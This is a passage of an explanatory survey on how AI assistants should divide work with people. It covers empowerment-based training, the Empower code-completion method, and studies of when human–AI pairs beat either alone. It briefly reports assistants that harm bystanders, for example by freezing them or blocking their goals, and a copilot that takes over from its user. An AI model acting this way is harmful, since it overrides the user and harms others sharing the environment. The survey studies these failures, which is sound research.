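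They compared this arrangement with an ordinary chat assistant, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for both. Sixteen people planned trips and another sixteen outlined stories, each working once with each system. Accuracy on the travel plans rose from 72.7 to 86.7 per cent when the AI led. Independent raters also preferred the stories from the AI-led system. The writers reported about 20 per cent less mental effort with it, but the reduction for travel planning wasn't statistically significant.

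Besides being in charge, the AI-led system had the advantages of a profile of each person's abilities and preferences and detailed guidelines for questioning, guiding and encouraging them. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped. It also didn't test the AI working alone, so it can't show whether involving the person improved the result. Some participants said they felt "carried along".

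Horvitz's rule supports part of the argument, because as models get better at guessing what people want, $p$ rises and more decisions cross the threshold for acting. In the renaming example, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.97 makes the question unnecessary. Mozannar and colleagues also note that if the assistant always waits for a request, the user needs an accurate idea of what it can do and has to interrupt her work to ask.

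But a more capable model doesn't make a deleted database easier to restore. If a wrong action has a payoff of −20, the assistant should still ask at $p = 0.97$. An assistant that decides when to ask the user also has to know how often it is wrong. Suppose it believes $p$ is 0.97 in the renaming example when it is really 0.8. It will act, for an average payoff of 0.4, although asking would have given 0.7, and the user won't know there was a question to ask. The developers' reports of misunderstood tasks, and the finding that models asked less the longer they reasoned, suggest that such overconfidence is a practical concern.

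The AI can lead the work while the user decides how much a mistake matters. LookOut began conversations by itself, but its users could set a value for each outcome, or simply choose the two probabilities at which it would ask and act. A user of a modern agent could similarly let it rename functions freely but require it to ask before deleting data.

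## Can an assistant be trained to leave the important choices to the user?

A rule such as "ask before deleting data" covers only the choices the user thought of in advance. An assistant that could recognise important choices by itself would need fewer rules, so researchers have looked for a measure of importance to use in training. Their main candidate is empowerment, which measures the user's influence on what happens next and doesn't require knowing her goal.

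### Measuring a user's influence

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied the idea to assistants and tested it with real people. They define the empowerment of a state $s$ as the highest possible mutual information between a sequence of the user's actions, $A$, and the state $S_T$ that follows $T$ steps later:

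$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s) = \max_{p(A)} \left[H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)\right]$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high if many outcomes are possible, and the second is low if the user's actions determine which one happens. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Someone who can walk into any of four rooms has 2 bits, and someone who can't leave the room she is in has none. If a machine throws her into one of the four rooms at random, she also has none, because her actions don't affect which room she ends up in.

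In one of Du and colleagues' illustrations, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal mistakenly picks B. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two would not empower her further, since one is too small for her and the other leads to the same place as C.

They tested this on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person too weak to move them. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where she wanted to go. The table shows how often she reached her goal in 100 trials. The numbers in brackets are the average number of steps in successful trials.

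| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither could make progress. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem, but in the centre it took nearly twice as many steps as an assistant choosing from a short list that contained the right goal. Inferring the goal is therefore better when the list is short and reliable.

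In the test with real people, 20 participants steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing site with the help of a copilot that could override them. The copilot saw their last 20 inputs but not the site. Du and colleagues trained one version to land successfully and gave another an extra reward for empowerment. They approximated empowerment by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how far apart the craft's final positions were. Participants landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the first copilot and 33 per cent with the second. They said the second kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters.

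When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot took over and hovered instead of letting the player land. A craft that has landed can't move any further, so keeping options open conflicts with finishing the task. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives another example of this problem. Having a child limits a family's choice of holiday destinations, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children.

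That paper also uses a different measure, effective empowerment, which is the influence of the actions the user actually takes. Du and colleagues' formula takes a maximum, so it also counts actions she could take but never would. If she visits each of the four rooms equally often, she has 2 bits under both measures. If she always goes to the kitchen, she still has 2 bits under Du and colleagues' measure but 0 under effective empowerment, because her action never varies.

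Training an assistant on effective empowerment relies on a program that learns to predict later states, both with and without the user's current action as input. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first prediction to the second. If the user's action raises the probability of the later state from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In three Overcooked kitchens, where a program that imitated people played the user, this assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3. An assistant that inferred a reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that moved at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. In one scene, the empowerment assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

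Under certain assumptions, greater influence also guarantees the user a better result. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $J$ is the user's average reward, $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better action, and $e$ is about 2.72. Raising $\mathcal{E}$ therefore raises the minimum that $J$ can be. The proof assumes that the user can reach every state and that her possible goals favour no state over any other. The second condition doesn't hold for code, because most of the texts a file could contain are gibberish that no programmer would want.

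### Training a coding assistant to stop

Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment to text in a method called Empower. It works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write, and prepares each training example as follows:

1. Cut a finished program at some point.
2. Have a language model read the code before the cut and give a probability to each token that comes next in the program. The model doesn't see the problem that the program solves, so it has to predict the code without being told the goal.
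3. Convert each probability into surprise, $-\log_2 p$, and add up the surprise token by token. Keep the longest stretch whose total stays below a threshold $\eta$.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch when it sees the code before the cut.

If $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the program, the cut comes after token $n$ and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability, then the number of tokens to keep is

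$$i^* = \max\left\{ i : -\sum_{j=1}^{i} \log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+j} \mid \ell_{1:n+j-1}) < \eta \right\}$$

Here is an example with a threshold of 0.32 bits.

| Next token | Probability | Surprise | Total so far | Suggest it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| Second | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.06 | yes |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.13 | yes |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.13 | no |

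The assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the user. Adding up surprise is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a threshold of 0.32 bits means the whole stretch must have a probability above about 80 per cent.

The link with empowerment is that an action can't have more influence than it has uncertainty:

$$I(\text{next token}; \text{later text}) \le H(\text{next token})$$

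If nearly everyone would type the same token, the user gains almost no influence by typing it herself, so the assistant might as well do it. Empower looks only one step ahead, so unlike the assistant in the kitchen, it doesn't plan for the user's later actions to have more influence.

The method needs only examples of text that people have written, but in the experiments a language model also stood in for the people. The training data were 4,138 programming contest problems, each with one attempted solution by Gemma-3-27B. The researchers kept both right and wrong solutions.

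### Results with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 contest problems, with a large language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer could type up to ten tokens after each suggestion. The researchers counted how many programs passed all their tests. They also calculated a discounted pass rate, which gives a failed program 0 and a successful one

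$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

Reading a suggested token therefore counts as a fifth of the effort of writing one. A correct 200-token program scores 0.90 if the user types all of it and 0.98 if she only reads and accepts it. The measure does not reward leaving choices to the user, so an assistant that could write every program correctly would get the best score.

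These are the results for assistants built from Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer.

| Assistant | Programs passed | Suggestions accepted | Discounted pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empower | 28.2% | 31.7% | 0.208 |
| Untrained | 17.0% | 29.7% | 0.134 |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 15.6% | 53.7% | 0.127 |
| Trained on the user's next 10 tokens | 10.4% | 25.7% | 0.074 |
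| Trained on the user's next 20 tokens | 9.7% | 16.5% | 0.066 |

Training an assistant to predict a fixed number of the user's tokens made it worse than leaving it untrained, but training it with Empower, which sets the number by how predictable the tokens are, made it better. The simulated programmer accepted the untrained assistant's short suggestions most often but solved far fewer problems with them than with Empower, which is further evidence that how often suggestions are accepted is a poor measure of how much they help.

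Ellis and colleagues originally summarised these tests as an average gain of 192 per cent over an assistant trained on the user's next tokens, but dropped that figure from the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The figure roughly matches the difference between the first and last rows of the table. The gain over the best alternative, the untrained assistant, was 66 per cent. Gains also varied with the models used. An assistant built from Qwen3-8B passed 21.8 per cent with Empower and 19.8 per cent without training but with the ten-token limit, a difference well within the margin of error. When Gemma played the programmer, Empower passed 17 to 18 per cent with all three assistant models, and no alternative passed more than about 10 per cent.

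The comparison doesn't include the simulated programmer working alone. The programmer was a model with 27 or 70 billion parameters, much larger than its assistants, which had 8 or 14 billion. Some of the assistants may have made its performance worse, and the results can't show whether Empower's assistant was one of them.

The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid and must avoid lava. They worked alone for 25 minutes and then spent up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other had no such training and wrote at most 20 tokens at a time.

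| | Empower | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference (p = 0.015) and the differences in acceptance and deleted characters were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance wasn't (p = 0.240). Both p-values match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double them.

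Participants took little text from either assistant, which the rates don't show. They accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, that comes to about 730 characters from Empower and 1,690 from the other. Participants then deleted a larger share of Empower's text, 22 per cent compared with 16. So they probably didn't prefer Empower because it saved more typing. They may have liked being interrupted less, since Empower showed each person about 120 fewer unwanted suggestions.

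Both acceptance rates are low for a code editor. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that users of JetBrains' editors accept about 30 per cent of the completions they see from its cloud service, though the two sources may count suggestions differently. Ellis and colleagues' participants used assistants that are weak by current standards, worked on contest problems rather than their own projects, and had already spent 25 minutes on the problem. The study reports what people preferred and typed, but not whether they finished sooner.

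The study used a threshold of 4, instead of the 0.32 used in the simulations, because people in a pilot had preferred it. If the threshold is in bits, it allows any stretch with a probability above about 6 per cent. After the three predictable tokens in the example, the assistant could make three even choices and would stop only before the fourth. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the limit was even looser. The result therefore supports stopping sooner than usual, but not necessarily at the first real choice.

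### Why completion helped here and not in Minecraft

Empower completes what the user would have typed anyway. The autocomplete-like assistant in the Minecraft game did much the same and barely helped. One likely explanation is that a correct prediction saves more work in an editor than in the game, but neither study tested this.

In an editor, the user and the assistant take turns, so she can accept a suggestion of 44 characters with one key and continue from where it ends. In Minecraft, both act at once. Even when the assistant correctly predicts her next block, she is already placing it by the time the assistant tries to, so the prediction saves her almost no work.

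Code also comes in long predictable runs, unlike building in Minecraft. The first three tokens in the Empower example have a joint probability of 91 per cent. Even the best imitator of Minecraft players typically gave the next action a probability of about 15 per cent, so three actions in a row would have a joint probability of only about 0.3 per cent.

### Predictable choices can matter

Empower's weakest assumption is its treatment of a choice as important if it is hard to predict. In the mailing-list example, the programmer has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Suppose 90 per cent of programs would compare e-mail addresses at that point. The comparison then adds only 0.15 bits of surprise, which brings the total, including the three predictable tokens before it, to 0.28 bits, still below the threshold. The assistant therefore writes the comparison and makes the one decision that the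 programmer needed to make herself.

The method can also overrate unimportant choices. If programmers are equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", the name has one bit of surprise, although the program runs the same either way. It also counts as one bit of influence, because the method uses the program's text as the later state, and the name stays in that text.

The two mistakes aren't equally serious. If the assistant stops at a trivial choice, the user types one more word, but if it passes through an important one, she can end up spending an hour on repairs. She has to accept the text before it enters her program, so she may catch the mistake when she reads the suggestion. But she may also miss a predictable mistake because it looks familiar, and people tend to read familiar lines less carefully than strange ones.

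A fixed surprise threshold works like Horvitz's rule for when to act, but with the same stakes for every line. Requiring a probability of 80 per cent makes sense if a wrong completion loses four times what a right one gains. Requiring only 6 per cent makes sense if a right completion gains about fifteen times what a wrong one loses. The lower threshold may suit a suggestion that the user can dismiss at a glance, but neither suits a line that deletes customer records, where even a 1 per cent chance of error may be too high. An assistant could use a stricter threshold for dangerous lines, but it would need more than surprise to identify them.

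Other researchers rely on people to indicate which choices are important. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent asks the programmer for design decisions and records them in a list called a Decision Bank. The agent writes code from the list, and the programmer uses the list to check how the program behaves. In the mailing-list case, "What makes two customers the same?" could become an entry even if the model predicted an answer with high confidence. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) similarly suggests letting users delegate the execution of a task but specify where the agent needs their approval. Both approaches require more of the user's attention than Empower does, because the user has to answer questions or set checkpoints.

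A third approach is to define importance by consequences. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether a chat assistant declines to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, for a user who says she will act on its answer. Models consistently declined in early trials, so the designers made the test harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. If the user has sent three messages complaining about her manager, a model might predict with great confidence that she will quit. By Empower's measure, her decision would then have little influence, although few choices matter more to her.

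### When helping one person harms another

Empowerment also depends on whose actions the developer counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies bystanders, people who share the environment but aren't served by the assistant. In one of its examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which leaves the rest of the team with fewer times to meet. In another, a coding assistant's changes to shared infrastructure break other developers' work.

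They built 400 random layouts of a 5 by 5 grid with walls and boxes. In each, a simulated user and a simulated bystander walked to goals of their own, and each got a new goal after reaching the last. The researchers trained one assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment, $J_B$, with what it was when the assistant acted at random:

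$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. The table shows how often this happened, with 100 layouts for each row.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
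| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The goal-inferring assistant in the last row froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

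The 96 per cent rate is strong evidence that an assistant can learn to harm a bystander without being instructed to. The rates near 50 per cent are harder to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect could be counted as harmful in about half the layouts by chance. A random assistant is also an odd standard for comparison, because it may sometimes move a box out of the bystander's way. Comparing the two columns is more useful, because they used the same layouts. The difference between them was significant only in the last two rows, in which the assistant had the most power. In those rows, the assistant did less harm when its objective was the user's empowerment than when it was the user's goal.

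An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for empowering both people. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Rewarding it for empowering both increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Overall, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer, so a developer has to decide how much weight each person deserves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that the original measure of empowerment cannot combine several people's interests and leaves out whether they reach their goals and how well they can reason.

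A programmer working alone on a file affects no one else. In a shared project, an assistant that makes its user's next edit easier can change a function that ten colleagues rely on, and a measure calculated only from the user's actions won't account for what those colleagues lose.

### From support to replacement

Even an assistant that stops in the right places can later be retrained to help replace its user. Empower's stopping point depends on one number, which anyone who can retrain the model can raise. They can also reverse the aim. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that changing a sign would make its method minimise a person's empowerment, which somebody could use against political opponents.

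As models improve, the assistant can replace more of the user's actions even if nobody changes the threshold. In the worked example, the assistant left the fourth token to the user because its probability was 0.5. If a later model gives that token a probability of 0.95, its surprise drops from 1 bit to 0.07, and the total for all four tokens is 0.21 bits. The same method would then train the assistant to write the fourth token.

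The user's work can supply the data for that improvement. Each time the assistant stops and the user types her decision, the editor can record an example of the judgement that the model lacked. It can also record which suggestions she rejected and whether the finished program worked. The better an assistant is at finding the choices people still make, the better it is at finding examples worth collecting. A company that keeps these records can use them to train a model that can do more without her, which may reduce her bargaining power.

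Training alone therefore can't ensure that a promise to "augment, not replace" workers is kept. That also depends on who may record the work, who may train on the records, and what the employer does with the resulting model. Workers could negotiate limits on these uses individually or through a union, and a contract could bar an AI company from training on its customers' sessions. Each restriction has a drawback, because the same records could make the assistant more helpful to its users.

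How far this process goes will depend on the kind of choice. Some work keeps its value because people want a human to be responsible for it. Other choices depend on facts that no model can infer from past programs, such as the fact that some married couples on one company's mailing list share an e-mail address. The programmer has to supply that fact the first time, but once she has written it into the code, the next assistant that reads the file can use it without her help.

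## When does a person with AI do better than the AI alone?

It makes sense for an assistant to leave a choice to the user if she will choose better than it would, or wants to make the choice herself. Researchers have tested the first condition mainly on single judgements, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. These judgements have a correct answer, so they can measure how often a person, an AI and the two together get it right. The pair achieves complementary team performance if it makes fewer errors than either does alone.

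Many studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this result human augmentation. It uses "synergy" for cases where a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. The paper illustrates the difference with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for two tasks.

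| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the AI's help, people judged hotel reviews 14 points more accurately than they did alone, but the AI alone would have scored 4 points higher still. Only the bird task shows complementary team performance. The weaker test, whether a person does better with the AI than without it, is enough when the law requires a person to decide, because the only choice left is whether to give that person an AI. It can't show whether the task needs a person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits for human–AI teams but that they defined effectiveness inconsistently, so a reported benefit doesn't establish that a team did better than its AI alone.

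### Ten cases in a hundred

Suppose a doctor and an AI judge the same 100 X-rays. The AI is right on 80 and the doctor on 70, including 10 that the AI gets wrong. Both are therefore right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 60 | 20 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 10 |

If the only possible answers are "fracture" and "no fracture", the person and the AI disagree on 30 X-rays. They make the same mistake on another 10, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. By choosing between their answers, they can get at most 90 right: the 60 that both read correctly, plus the 20 and 10 that only one of them does.

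To reach 90, the doctor has to overrule the AI on her 10 X-rays and on no others. Let $s$ be the share of those 10 on which she overrules it, and $f$ the share of the 20 on which she overrules it although it was right. The pair then gets

$$80 + 10s - 20f$$

X-rays right, which is more than 80 only if $s$ is more than twice $f$.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | AI errors she corrects | Right answers she overrules | Pair's total |
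| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the AI | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Always follows herself | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 75 |
| Overrules with some skill | 8 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| Overrules with more skill | 8 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 85 |

A doctor who corrects 8 of the AI's 10 errors may therefore add nothing. A better AI makes her task harder. Suppose a later model is right on 90 X-rays, and the doctor is still right on 70 but is the only one right on 3. The AI is then the only one right on 23, so to match the AI alone, she has to be almost eight times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right.

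Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares the pair with whichever of the two was better on each case. The pair can beat this standard only if it produces a new answer instead of choosing one of the two given. For example, if the true value is 10 and the two estimates are 8 and 12, their average is exactly right. Averaging doesn't help in the same way with yes-or-no questions. If a doctor gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.8 and the AI gives it 0.6, the average of 0.7 is worse than the doctor's estimate. Ferrario suggests that research on high-stakes decisions may need rethinking if this is the right standard. The standard seems too strict for deciding whether to involve a person, because nobody knows beforehand who will be right on each case.

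### Correcting each other's mistakes

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this count. They assume that when the person and the AI agree, the pair keeps the shared answer. Complementary team performance then requires two things:

- When the pair sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
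- When the pair sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

The two conditions together are also sufficient. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition implies the second, so only the first needs checking.

Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. Most of the AIs were simulated. The last two columns show how many times a clinician kept her first answer when the AI disagreed.

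| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Stayed and was right | Stayed and was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
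| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the last three studies, clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, and clinicians using the AI did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians using it did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it.

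Their own counts suggest a different problem, which is that clinicians deferred too little to a better adviser. In the four failures, there were 2,016 cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and clinicians kept their wrong answer in 66 per cent of them. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer only 14 per cent of the time. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may have made them less willing to change it.

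The bleeding study closely resembles the X-ray example. Only the AI was right in 20 per cent of decisions, and only the clinician in 9 per cent. Clinicians kept their own answer 85 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, but also 63 per cent of the time when it was right. To beat the AI, they had to be about twice as likely to keep their answer when the AI was wrong as when it was right, but they were only 1.3 times as likely.

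The X-ray study had the largest gain, although it broke the assumption about shared answers. Clinicians changed 26 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, correcting 10 errors but making 16 correct answers wrong. The general form of the theorem subtracts that net loss of 6 from the gains made where the two disagreed. Those gains were 36 relative to the AI and 33 relative to the clinicians, so the pair still did much better than either alone. The study was very small, however, with only 7 orthopaedists and 12 images.

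### Counting the same evidence twice

A person may also do worse after seeing good advice than without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even if she weighs her own evidence correctly. A radiologist who suspects a fracture becomes more confident when the AI reports one too, but if both are relying on the same shadow in the image, she has counted one piece of evidence twice.

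The marginal value of an AI's advice is the most a person could gain from it. Amin and colleagues measure it in much the same way as Guo and colleagues, by comparing the best the person could do with and without the advice. It can be larger or smaller than the value of the advice by itself. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If they use separate evidence, one flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, but two raise it to 83 per cent. Only two flags together would justify a treatment that requires a probability above 50 per cent. If the AI only summarises an image that the doctor has already read well, the marginal value of its advice is close to zero.

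What she actually gains is this marginal value minus the loss from using the advice badly. To calculate both, Amin and colleagues imagine a world made up of many small, equally informative clues about an unknown quantity. The person has some of the clues and the AI has others. Their overlap is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{AI's clues that the person already has}}{\text{all the AI's clues}}$$

The person combines the AI's estimate with her own as if they had no clues in common. Let $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ measure the precision of general background knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues. A higher number means a more reliable estimate. With $T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$, the expected squared errors are

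$$L_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0 + \tau_H} \qquad L_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0 + \tau_A} \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

The first term for the pair is the error they would have if they shared no clues, and the second is the error added by the clues they share. Suppose $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues.

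| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | Person alone |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Person with AI |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | AI alone |

A weak AI gives a person little new evidence, and double-counting the clues they share does more harm than the new evidence does good. An AI about as good as the person adds enough new evidence to help. A somewhat stronger AI would do better alone, because the person dilutes its estimate with clues it has already used.

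Advice helps the person once the AI's precision exceeds $(\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$. When the overlap $\lambda$ is below one half, this threshold is negative, so even a weak AI helps. Setting the last two error formulas equal gives the point at which the AI should work alone. For a person with a precision of 1, the three regimes are as follows.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
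| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | never | AI's precision below 1.71 | above 1.71 |
| 67% | below 0.67 | between 0.67 and 1.11 | above 1.11 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

With these values, the middle column disappears once the overlap reaches 75 per cent. Complementary team performance is possible only if a gradually improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace her. When she already has nearly all the AI's evidence, it becomes good enough to replace her first.

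Amin and colleagues write that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" in their model if AI improves and people's use of it doesn't. This conclusion depends mostly on the second condition. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so the case for removing her comes entirely from her mistakes in using the advice. They leave learning to future work and suggest interfaces that separate new information from what the person already has.

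The AI must also be able to get enough evidence. With an overlap of 10 per cent, it needs almost six times the person's precision before it should work alone. If much of the relevant evidence exists only in conversations or in the user's memory, the AI may never become that precise. In the model, overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, but in practice a new source of data could raise or lower it.

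### Results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$). They did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, though this difference varied with the circumstances.

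| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Person more accurate than AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Separate subtasks assigned in advance | +0.22 (not significant) |

In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This explains much of why the results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Someone who follows some of a more accurate AI's advice improves on her own judgement, but loses accuracy each time she rejects a correct answer. Vaccaro and colleagues add that people who are better at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

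Creative tasks had a statistically significant advantage over decisions, although the gain for creative tasks was not itself significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that suit a person, such as the idea for a picture, with routine parts that suit an AI. This is plausible, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks. There is even less evidence on assigning subtasks in advance, with only three experiments.

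The overall result may apply less well today. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments predate the strongest language models and that many used simple classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the original analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. So generative AI has not, on average, brought the gains that seemed likely from the earlier results on creative tasks.

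AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may have gone undetected. Few of the results are relevant here, because more than nine in ten came from experiments that never tested the AI alone. An employer can't learn from those experiments whether the person improved the outcome.

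Neither meta-analysis shows what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Typically, participants judged about 30 cases in one session and never found out which of their answers were right. Without that feedback, people have little chance of learning when to overrule the AI.

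Only 10 of the papers included feedback. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the pair scored 0.31 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, the pair scored 0.30 above, although the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. In three studies with detailed records, participants learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful signals about its quality. This learning would raise the pair's accuracy towards the AI's, but to exceed the AI's accuracy, people would also need to recognise its errors.

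### Combining people's answers with GPT-5-mini's

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that picked either an AI's answer or the majority answer of several people, based on how confident each side was, so nobody had to decide whom to trust. The answers came from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions covered general and scientific knowledge, long texts and the detection of deception. Researchers call it deferral when an AI hands a case to a person because it is unsure.

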